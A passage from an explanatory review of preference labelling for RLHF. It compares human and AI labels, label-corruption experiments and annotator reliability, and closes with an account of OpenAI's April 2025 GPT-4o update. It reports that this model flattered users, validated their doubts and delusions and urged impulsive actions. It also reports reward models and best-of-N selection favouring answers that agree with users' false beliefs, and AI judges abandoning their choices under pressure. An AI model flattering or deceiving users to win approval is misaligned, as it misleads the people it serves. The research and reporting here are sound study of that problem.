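The advantage of human labels did not carry over to a test by Ivison and colleagues, though most of the 11 benchmarks they used measure knowledge and skills rather than which answer a person would prefer. They used DPO to train one copy of a stronger model, with 13 billion parameters, on AlpacaFarm's human labels and another on its GPT-4 labels. The average score was 56.8 before this training, 56.2 after training on human labels and 56.9 after training on GPT-4 labels. On instruction following, GPT-4 labels raised the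 score by 2.1 points and human labels by 0.3, but GPT-4 is the judge in two of the tests in that category. The GPT-4 set was also twice as large, and both sets compared answers from a weaker model than the one being trained.

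## AI labels in place of human ones: from direct substitution to Skywork-Reward-V2

In AlpacaFarm, people slightly preferred the policy trained on human labels to the one trained on GPT-4 labels, with win rates of 55% and 50%. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023), a similar experiment at Google, found a smaller gap. It compared ordinary RLHF with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the preference labels.

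### The same pairs, labelled again by PaLM 2

The researchers took pairs that humans had already labelled, from OpenAI's 2020 comparisons of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's 2022 comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and had Google's PaLM 2 Large label them again. The prompt contained instructions, the text, the two answers and the closing words "Preferred Response=". The label consisted of the probabilities that PaLM 2 gave to "1" and "2" as the next token. Because the order of the answers influenced PaLM 2, the researchers had it label each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Asking PaLM 2 to explain its reasoning first brought its labels closer to the human ones.

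A probability label carries more information than a click, which does not show whether the choice was close or obvious. A label of 0.6 for A trains the reward model to score A 0.405 points above B, while a label of 0.9 trains it to score A 2.2 points above B. This helps only if PaLM 2's probabilities resemble how people actually split between the two responses.

Lee and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy on each set of labels, using the smallest PaLM 2, and asked people to rank the policies' answers:

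| Comparison, judged by people | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from human labels preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Policy from AI labels preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Policy from AI labels preferred to policy from human labels | 50% | 52% |

For harmlessness, people rated each answer separately. They judged 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels.

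This is better evidence than AlpacaFarm's about the effect of the label source, because both reward models were trained on the same pairs. But the human labels were not the best available. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with only about 63% of those they checked, and the company's red-teaming data contained few good replies to harmful requests. A flat refusal also gets the top harmlessness score, so the 88% does not show that the policy was more useful.

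The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Even when the labeller was as small as the policy, the trained policy's summaries beat the starting model's 68% of the time. In another version, the researchers dropped the reward model and had a small PaLM 2 score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting policies to the starting models 74% of the time for summaries and 66% for helpful dialogue. In the dialogue test, the policy improved using scores from the same model it started from.

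Training on human and AI labels together did no better than training on human labels alone. PaLM 2's labels may have mostly repeated what the human labels already contained, or their errors may have cancelled the benefit of having more data.

### Whether people and models judge the same thing

Two policies can be equally popular even if they were trained on labels from judges with different tastes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) compared the labels directly in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each pair was judged by two of 33 computer science graduate students, who had an hour of training. On one occasion the students scored each answer from 1 to 5, and on another they chose the better answer and said whether it was a little or much better. The researchers deliberately left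 "quality" undefined.

The students' weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones, was 0.48 for single scores and 0.43 for comparisons. Comparing two answers, as annotators do in RLHF, was therefore no more consistent than scoring them one at a time. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the answer favoured by a student's scores matched the student's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting ties as a third option.

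The language models agreed with one another much more. Their weighted kappa was above 0.8 in most pairings, and the lowest was 0.75. They agreed only moderately with the students, and less than the students agreed with each other, although larger models matched the students better. The items that the students disagreed on also differed from those that the models disagreed on. The overlap between the students' list of ambiguous items and the models' list was below 0.07, on a measure where 1 means the lists are identical. The overlap between the students' own lists for the two formats was 0.25.

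These figures exaggerate the contrast. The high agreement comes from labels based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a model. The answer with lower perplexity counted as the preferred one, so the labels record which answer the model was more likely to write, not necessarily which it would judge better. Many of the pairings also compared a model with its own instruction-tuned version. When Dsouza and Kovatchev asked four models to judge the answers directly, the correlation with the students' labels was at most 0.25, and for the smallest model there was none.

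The overlap is small partly because the models rarely disagreed. The students differed sharply on about 94 of the 720 comparisons. If two models differed sharply on only ten, the overlap would be just 0.19 even if all ten were among those 94.

None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how well a leading 2026 model would match the students. They do show a risk in using several models as if they were several people. Suppose 55% of people prefer A and 45% prefer B, but five models all choose A. The labels then look unanimous, and a sixth model with similar training would not reveal the disagreement among people. The reward model learns a large gap between A and B even though the public is almost evenly divided.

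### Mechanical Turk against GPT-4 on questions with answers

AI labels looked much stronger in a study of errors in existing datasets. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, asked annotators whether a piece of text was consistent with a source, such as a summary with its article or a claim with the evidence for it. They measured agreement with a version of kappa for groups of annotators:

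| Annotators | All items | Items where models disputed the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, three per item | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 with four different prompts | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Four different models | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Two experts, before discussion | not measured | 0.49 |
| Two experts, after discussion | not measured | 0.85 |

The workers did barely better than chance, even though the researchers had rejected clearly bad submissions. But the workers had met only minimal requirements, so the result does not apply to trained or carefully selected annotators. The 0.71 for GPT-4 measures how consistently one model answers four wordings of the same question, so the figure for four different models is a fairer comparison with a group of workers. That figure is still far higher than the workers'.

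Consistent answers can still be wrong, so the experts' judgments matter more. The experts, two of the paper's authors, reviewed the labels that differed from the models' and found that between 6% and 21% of the original labels in each dataset were wrong. When the models' combined confidence was above 95%, the original label was wrong in more than two thirds of these disagreements. Automatically reversing such labels improved a small classifier trained on them. However, Nahum and colleagues accepted the original label whenever it matched the models', so they could not find mistakes that people and models shared.

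The result does not carry over to preferences, because a summary's accuracy can be checked against the source text. Two experts who disagree can reread it, and in this study they resolved most of their differences. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health answers, however, kept their separate standards even after discussing them. When experts' standards differ in this way, a model that always gives the same verdict may only be applying one standard consistently. Many preference labels do depend partly on facts, though, so a model that detects an invented statistic could help an annotator who missed it.

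### How Skywork-Reward-V2 combines people and models

The Chinese developer Skywork AI had people label a small part of its data and used their judgements to guide models in labelling the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. The pairs already had labels from people or models, but the quality of those labels was uneven. The researchers kept 26 million pairs and used them to train eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters.

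In the first stage, a language model wrote notes on each of about a million pairs. The notes gave the task type, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want from an answer, and a guideline for judging that pair.

Human annotators then verified a small set under a strict protocol. They had to check factual claims with a search engine, and they had a language model run any code to see whether it worked. They could ask chatbots for help but had to make the decision themselves. They also corrected the notes. Skywork calls the resulting labels "gold" and the labels from AI judges "silver".

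The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. Its mistakes determined which pairs to label next. For each gold pair, let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the human annotator chose. If p was 0.5 or less, the researchers fetched the eight most similar pairs from the unverified pool. Otherwise they fetched

8 × (1 − p), rounded up

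so a gold pair with p = 0.6 brought in four new pairs and one with p = 0.95 brought in one. The work therefore concentrated on whatever the reward model found difficult.

AI judges labelled the new pairs. For each pair, the researchers found similar pairs with gold labels and put them in the prompt as examples. Several strong models each judged the pair more than once, with the answers in random order. The researchers combined the verdicts within each model and then across models, to reduce the influence of any one model's bias. They ran this cycle eight times.

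The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no human annotators. The researchers kept a pair's existing label if it matched the preference of the best reward model so far. Otherwise, the AI judges decided, again with gold examples in the prompt. As a further check, the researchers trained a separate reward model only on human-verified labels. They kept a pair if its existing label matched the preference of this model and of either the AI judges or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without new labelling.

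That left about 14 million discarded pairs. In an experimental version, Liu, Zeng and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in discarded pairs and trained on those too, which raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the discarded labels therefore seem to have been wrong by the benchmarks' standards.

Swapping a label makes sense if the original annotator chose an answer with a false date, but if the annotator preferred the sadder of two poems, swapping replaces one person's taste with the majority's. Although the protocol had separate guidelines for controversial prompts, each pair still got a single winner, so the method cannot record disagreement.

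### What the human annotators added

In the first of the eight cycles, the researchers measured how much each part of the method contributed. They started from a reward model trained on the initial data, added pairs filtered in different ways, and averaged the resulting benchmark scores. Filtering by AI judges alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering by human annotators raised the score 2.3 points above the initial model's. Giving the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points.

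Taken alone, these figures suggest that people can do something that models cannot. A second experiment, which varied how the annotators worked, points to a different explanation:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new data (the initial reward model) | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The AI-written notes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
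| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people labelled a different subset of pairs in each condition. Reward models trained on these subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the gain of 0.4 is too small to interpret. Annotators who only read two answers and picked one, as most annotators in RLHF have done, may have been hardly more useful than the AI judges. Most of the benefit appeared when annotators could look things up, run code and consult a model.

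The AI judges appear to have worked from a prompt, without a search engine, so the comparison mixes the effect of using people instead of models with the effect of having tools. A test with four groups (people and models, each with and without tools) would have separated the two. AI agents now routinely search the web and run code, and an agent following Skywork's protocol might recover much of the 2.3 points. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suggest that their judges' limited ability may explain the poor result for AI filtering.

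Careful checking clearly mattered more than volume. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs failed to improve on the initial reward model, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to overtake the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion. The finished models did better still:

| Reward model | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | Predicting people's choices |
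|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's earlier model | 8 billion | 69.1 | 62.2 |
| Best earlier open model | 70 billion | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 8 billion | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| The same with swapped labels added | 8 billion | 88.6 | 79.8 |

The last column comes from PPE Preference, a benchmark that uses real human choices. It is the most relevant of the seven for RLHF, and the 13-point gain over the 70-billion-parameter model is large. The new model was also much harder to mislead with style. It scored 86.5 on the part of another benchmark where style is most deceptive, compared with 49.3 for Skywork's earlier model of the same size.

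Some of the other benchmarks are weaker evidence of human preferences. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to score the answers in its test, and people agreed with GPT-4's preferences on 75.4% of sampled pairs for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. Skywork's model scored 86.4 on this benchmark, so it may match GPT-4 better than people do. If a reward model agrees with GPT-4 on 86% of pairs and people agree with GPT-4 on 77%, the reward model and people could agree with each other on anywhere from 63% to 91% of pairs. A higher score on such a test shows that a reward model agrees more with GPT-4, but it may not agree more with people.

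The experiments that separate the effects of human and AI curation evaluate only reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report good results when training policies with the finished reward models, but did not compare a policy trained on AI-filtered data with one trained on human-filtered data.

### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Skywork used human labels as examples and as a test. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use them to estimate how far an AI judge's labels lean and then subtract the error. This needs some pairs with both a human and an AI label. The corrected training loss is

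loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels)

where the part in brackets comes from the pairs that have both. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, the method also gives more weight to the ones that resemble the AI-labelled answers.

Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 52% of pairs and an AI judge prefers it in 66%. If a developer mixes 1,000 human labels with 9,000 AI labels, the combined labels favour the longer answer in 64.6% of pairs, which is almost as biased as the AI labels alone. If the AI judge also labels the 1,000 human-labelled pairs, the developer can measure the 14-point gap, subtract it from the AI figure and get an estimate of about 52%. This may help explain why Lee and colleagues gained nothing from combining the two kinds of label.

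The 9,000 AI labels then add more precision when the judge agrees with people more often. If the judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 1,200 human labels alone, so the AI labels have added the equivalent of only 200 human labels. If the judge leans by four points and disagrees on 5% of pairs, the estimate is about as precise as one from 3,300 human labels.

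Xia and colleagues tested the method by training policies. For summaries, they built a preference for length into a small AI judge, which then agreed with the trusted labels on 63% of pairs. They varied the share of trusted labels and measured how often the policy's summary beat the reference:

| Share of trusted labels | Labels simply mixed | Labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
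| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

With trusted labels throughout, the win rate was 81.6%. Correcting the AI labels with 10% trusted data did about as well as mixing in 30%. But the trusted labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5, standing in for people, and Haiku also judged these results. With GPT-6 Luna as the judge, the gains were between 0.4 and 2.2 points, and the smallest was within the margin of error. The experiment shows that the correction can pull a policy towards a chosen standard, but it doesn't show how well the correction would work with real annotators, who make mistakes of their own, or with biases that were not introduced deliberately.

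The method also depends on the trusted labels being independent of AI. If annotators secretly ask a chatbot, as many on Mechanical Turk seem to have done, the developer measures the gap between two AI systems and corrects towards the chatbot's answers instead of human judgment.

Other work from 2026 looks for better ways to spend a limited budget for human effort. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) treats human comparisons of AI outputs as a middle tier, more informative than AI labels and cheaper than having an expert supply the correct answer, and derives how to divide the budget. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which also have critiques derived from human ones. Unlike a preference label, a critique can record that an annotator preferred an answer for its accuracy but disliked its length.

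### What developers say they do now

AI feedback entered the training of commercial assistants through Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. As Liu, Shi and Sun describe it, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and an AI judge then chooses one answer from each pair to produce preference labels. Anthropic trained the original reward model on both human and AI labels.

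People still supply some of the labels. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, says that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also says that training used synthetic data from other models, and that the later stages aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a published description of how Claude should behave. The card's account of training does not name the platforms, explain how they choose workers or give the shares of human and AI labels, so an outsider cannot tell whether people label most of the comparisons or only a small sample that guides the AI labels.

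### Where people are still needed

Mathematics and coding need human preference labels least, because a program can often check the answer. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that such checks measure only a narrow part of quality. For example, a test can show that code runs, but not whether a beginner would understand the explanation that comes with it.

For questions that a source can settle, models can do the first pass and people can examine the disputed labels. People should also check a random sample of the undisputed labels, since Nahum and colleagues' method would have missed any errors there.

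AI judges can also do much of what Coyne calls extending the designers' judgement. Designers can write down their principles, have a model apply them to millions of pairs, and compare a sample of its choices with their own. People still have to choose the principles and notice when a model follows their wording but not their intent, as InstructGPT's annotators may have done when they rewarded too much humility.

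Measuring AI judges' bias on general helpfulness still requires human labels, because AI labels alone cannot reveal a preference that all the judges share. A small sample can be enough. If an AI judge disagrees with people on 20% of pairs, 1,000 pairs with both labels would measure its bias towards longer answers to within about three percentage points, and the human labels would cost $300 at AlpacaFarm's rates. But a judge's bias may vary by subject, for example between medical advice and poetry. Measuring it in 50 subjects to the same precision would take 50,000 human labels, and more if the annotators need expertise.

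People are hardest to replace when a developer wants to know their opinions. An AI label on whether a joke is offensive is a prediction of what some group would say, and it can be checked only against that group's answers. If the annotators are supposed to decide a question on the public's behalf, even a perfect prediction of their answers would lack their authority.

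## How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

Xia and colleagues could correct an AI judge's bias because they had some trusted labels to compare it with. A developer that buys human labels may have no trusted labels, and may instead judge a batch by the accuracy of a reward model trained on it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately swapped labels before training to test how much label error this check misses. In a separate experiment, Wu swapped annotators' choices in front of them to see whether they would notice.

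### Defending a choice they had not made

Wu recruited 50 fluent English speakers from Prolific with approval rates of at least 95%. Each person compared 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and explained ten of their choices, each on a page that showed only one answer from the pair. Six of the pages showed the answer the person had chosen, but the other four showed the one they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

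Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. The explanations they wrote varied:

| What the explanation drew on | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The participant noticed the swap | 18 | 9% |
| The answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

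One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then substituted the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". But only about a fifth of participants' explanations defended the substituted answer this way, and more described the answer the person had originally picked.

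The swap came after the participant had chosen, and an ordinary annotation tool would have stored the original choice, so the 91% is not an error rate for labels. Some participants may also have noticed the swap without saying so at the time, since nine of the 39 described it in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment shows that people remember these choices poorly and can justify the opposite one, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that an annotator judged carefully.

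Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels on only 56.1% of pairs. If those labels are right 75% of the time and the participants' mistakes are independent of the labels' mistakes, the participants were right on about 62% of pairs.

Wu tried a similar trick on fifteen language models from eight providers, using 200 pairs. Each model chose an answer and explained why, then received a calm message naming the other answer as its choice. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. When the models had given only their choice, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of them. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

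Pressure had a much larger effect. When the message named the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. A judge that labels each pair in a single request receives neither kind of message, so these results matter mainly to developers who ask AI judges to review or discuss their labels.

### Swapping labels before training

In the corruption experiment, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of 160,800 training pairs from HH-RLHF. Wu then trained reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on another 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

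Wu measured pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, and the reward margin, which is the average of

r_preferred − r_rejected

over the test pairs. By a fitted curve, the margin halved when 16.3% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy fell much more slowly:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
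|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Randomly flipping labels shrinks the gap between two answers' scores without reversing it. This reduces the margin but not accuracy, which depends only on which answer scores higher. For example, flipping 18.75% of labels turns a 90% preference for answer A into 75%, which halves the score gap from 2.2 to 1.1 but still ranks A first.

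*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) had already reported this in reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy on four datasets. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but mostly stayed on the same side of it.

Accuracy barely moved at 10% corruption, but that description fits less well at 30%. The smaller model's accuracy started at only about 66% and fell 17.4 points when the labels carried no information, so its 4.5-point fall at 30% corruption was about a quarter of the possible loss. Small changes in accuracy can also hide larger changes in which pairs the model ranks correctly. At 10% corruption, about 6% of test pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, although some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs.

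The margin result for the larger model is harder to explain. If a reward model fitted the labels perfectly, random flips would halve the margin at a corruption rate of about 15% for pairs on which 95% of labels agree, and at no more than 25% for any pair. The smaller model's 16.3% is within this range, but the larger model's 32.6% is above it. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, but the two models also differed in architecture and learning rate. In Shen and colleagues' tests on HH-RLHF, a 7-billion-parameter model kept 79% of its accuracy when 30% of labels were flipped, while two smaller models kept about 89% and 90%.

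These rates are also in addition to the mistakes already in the data, which Wu puts at 10–15%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used an automatic tool that flagged 39% of HH-RLHF labels and 3.6% of HelpSteer labels as suspect, though such a tool can flag a close call as an error. It is therefore not safe to assume that a reward model can absorb one sixth wrong labels in a new batch.

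### Choosing the best of 64 answers

To test whether corrupted reward models pick worse answers, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest among the first N, for N from 1 to 64, and the reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored the selected answer.

When the reward model was trained on clean labels, using it to choose the best of 64 responses raised this score by 0.335. When 50% of the labels were swapped, its choices were no better than random, although the scores it gave the chosen responses kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

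Neither result at 50% is surprising, because labels flipped at that rate carry no information. *PaTaRM* (2025) likewise found that an ordinary reward model fell to chance at this rate. (Papers count noise differently. When half the labels in *Beyond Binary Preferences* were arbitrary, only about a quarter were wrong, and accuracy on one benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7%.)

The scores rise because the highest one is picked from a growing number of answers. If scores are pure noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest of four averages about 1.0, the highest of 16 about 1.8 and the highest of 64 about 2.3. A developer who watches only these scores would see them rise steadily whether or not the answers got better.

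At the milder corruption rates, which are more relevant to real data, the gain shrank as corruption increased. Changes in ranking must have caused this. The smaller margin cannot be the direct cause, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and halving every gap leaves the winner unchanged. This makes accuracy more useful than Wu's results alone suggest, and *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy benchmark strongly predicted best-of-N performance.

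The size of the gaps between scores matters more in reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so halving every gap, which cuts the variance to a quarter, raises the bound by about 59%. Developers usually rescale scores before training, which restores the gaps if they all shrank by the same factor but not if they shrank unevenly.

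Wu did not train a policy, and no person judged the chosen answers. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained policies with DPO on summaries and helpful dialogue. A large reward model supplied the correct labels and judged the results. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model slightly at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%.

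### The same number of errors, all in one direction

All these experiments used errors with no common direction. Suppose instead that a developer buys 1,000 labels, of which 250 are wrong. In 600 of the pairs the better answer is the longer one, and in 400 it is the shorter one. The wrong labels may be scattered at random, or they may all favour the longer answer:

| | Random errors | Errors towards length |
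|---|---|---|
| Correct labels where the longer answer is better | 75% | 100% |
| Correct labels where the shorter answer is better | 75% | 37.5% |
| Pairs that the reward model ranks correctly | 100% | 60% |
| Reward model's agreement with new labels from the same annotators | 75% | 85% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 62.5% | 81% |

The example assumes that the reward model can tell the two kinds of pair apart and learns the majority label for each. If the errors are random, the model still ranks every pair correctly. If they favor longer responses, it ranks 40% of the pairs the wrong way round, yet the batch with these errors looks better on both checks that don't need trusted labels.

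Optimisation then makes the difference between random noise and shared bias larger. Pure noise makes best-of-N no better than choosing an answer at random, but a bias that annotators share can make it worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, wrote prompts in which a user states a false belief, and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average, and for those prompts best-of-N chose agreement more often as N grew.

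Even a slight bias in the labels can matter. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider annotators whose stressful working conditions move a preference from 50% to 53%. At τ = 0.1, the ideal policy would then give the favoured answer 77% of the time instead of 50%. They also calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 provide only as much information as 48 independent ones if labels within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Both calculations are illustrations, and nobody has measured such an effect in preference labelling.

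Real errors probably fall between the two columns of the table. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flipped label as depending on the content of the pair.

In one test of less uniform corruption, Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins or the 30% with the smallest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. One would expect the reverse, since the two answers in a close pair are nearly equally good. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between uniform errors and errors concentrated on close pairs, so Wu's result needs repeating before a developer relies on it.

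### Checking a batch of labels

A buyer of labels needs checks that can detect both kinds of error:

| Check | Random errors | Errors that share a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | Falls | Can rise |
| Repeated items | Fewer matches | Little change |
| Accuracy on held-out labels from the same batch | Falls | Can rise |
| Accuracy on trusted labels | Falls slightly | Falls where the shared preference is wrong |
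| Margin on trusted labels | Falls sharply | Falls or reverses where the shared preference is wrong |
| Reward scores during best-of-N | Rise anyway | Rise anyway |

Random labeling errors lower accuracy more on held-out labels from the same batch than on Wu's test set, because the held-out labels contain errors too. If 30% of both the training and held-out labels are flipped and true accuracy falls from 66% to 61.5%, measured accuracy falls to about 55%. Low accuracy can also mean that the pairs are difficult, so the buyer needs an earlier batch of similar pairs for comparison.

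Having experts relabel a sample is still the most direct check, but an overall error rate is not enough. Both batches in the example are 75% correct, so a random audit would not distinguish them. The buyer should also check the labels separately on pairs where a likely shortcut gives the wrong answer. Among 100 pairs in which the shorter answer is better, the batch with random errors would have about 75 correct labels, and the other batch would have about 38.

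The buyer should ask for each annotator's individual labels, not just the majority label. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compares crowdworkers with screened experts, found that large disagreements on individual items can disappear in a ranking of a few models. Its search for suitable data also showed that few public datasets keep each annotator's labels.

A small trusted set can help find bad labels in a large batch. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each training label worsened a reward model's predictions on trusted pairs. When they flipped 6.56% of labels to favour longer answers, as few as 50 trusted pairs were enough to detect the bias. They also tested the original HH-RLHF labels, using trusted pairs with good short answers. People judged 47 of the 100 most suspect labels to be wrong, compared with 13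 of 100 chosen at random.

Reading some of the data is still worthwhile, because mistakes can also enter after labelling. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of AI labels, that people discovered only by inspecting the data months after release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

Once a buyer has found suspect labels, removing them seems safer than reversing them. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods by training policies on four datasets. Removing labels that contradicted most of six reward models gave the highest average reward on all four. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal raised the average from 6.3 to 8.5, while reversing the same labels lowered it to 3.2. These averages came from another reward model, so the result could partly reflect scoring tendencies that reward models share.

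## Users as annotators: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer has much less control over ratings from its own users than over labels it buys, because it can audit purchased labels and stop using the annotators who supplied bad ones. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Unlike most of the evidence on annotators, the incident involved a model that hundreds of millions of people used. But OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

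### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how memory was used and added fresher data.

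Users give a thumbs rating to a single answer, whereas a preference label records a comparison between answers. A developer can still use the ratings, for example by training a reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up. OpenAI does not describe how it converted the ratings into a reward or how much weight it gave them.

OpenAI meant the update to make ChatGPT's personality "more intuitive and effective", according to its first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Instead, the answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second post adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

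OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt as a temporary fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it.

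The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings among the measures it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whatever users' reasons for giving them. AlpacaFarm had a similar weakness, since the same pool of workers apparently supplied the training labels and judged the results.

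Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, but by the company's account none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

Press reports describe a clearer warning. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites four employees who said users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. The two accounts differ on what the testers said, but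 in both, users' approval outweighed experts' judgement.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Later in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reported "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy.

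### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

The second post appeared only a week after the release, and its wording separates what OpenAI had observed from what it was inferring:

| Reported as fact | Offered as a likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs ratings | The ratings "likely" amplified the shift towards agreement |
| Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone | The changes "may have" tipped the balance in combination |
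| The released model was noticeably more sycophantic | The changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check |
| Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model | Memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, with no evidence of a broad effect |

Several harmless-looking changes could plausibly have done this together. Suppose the main reward puts a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the gap by 0.4 points towards flattery. One change alone leaves the candid answer 0.6 points ahead. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the policy that exactly solves the training objective at τ = 0.1 would then be candid 99.8% of the time, so tests of each change alone would have found almost no effect. With all three changes, the flattering answer is 0.2 points ahead and the policy is candid only 12% of the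 time.

These numbers are invented, and the same arithmetic would hold whether the thumbs ratings caused all of the shift or very little of it. To measure their share, OpenAI would have had to retrain the update without the ratings and compare how sycophantic the two models were. It may have done this since, but it has not reported such a test in its posts.

### How users' ratings can lean

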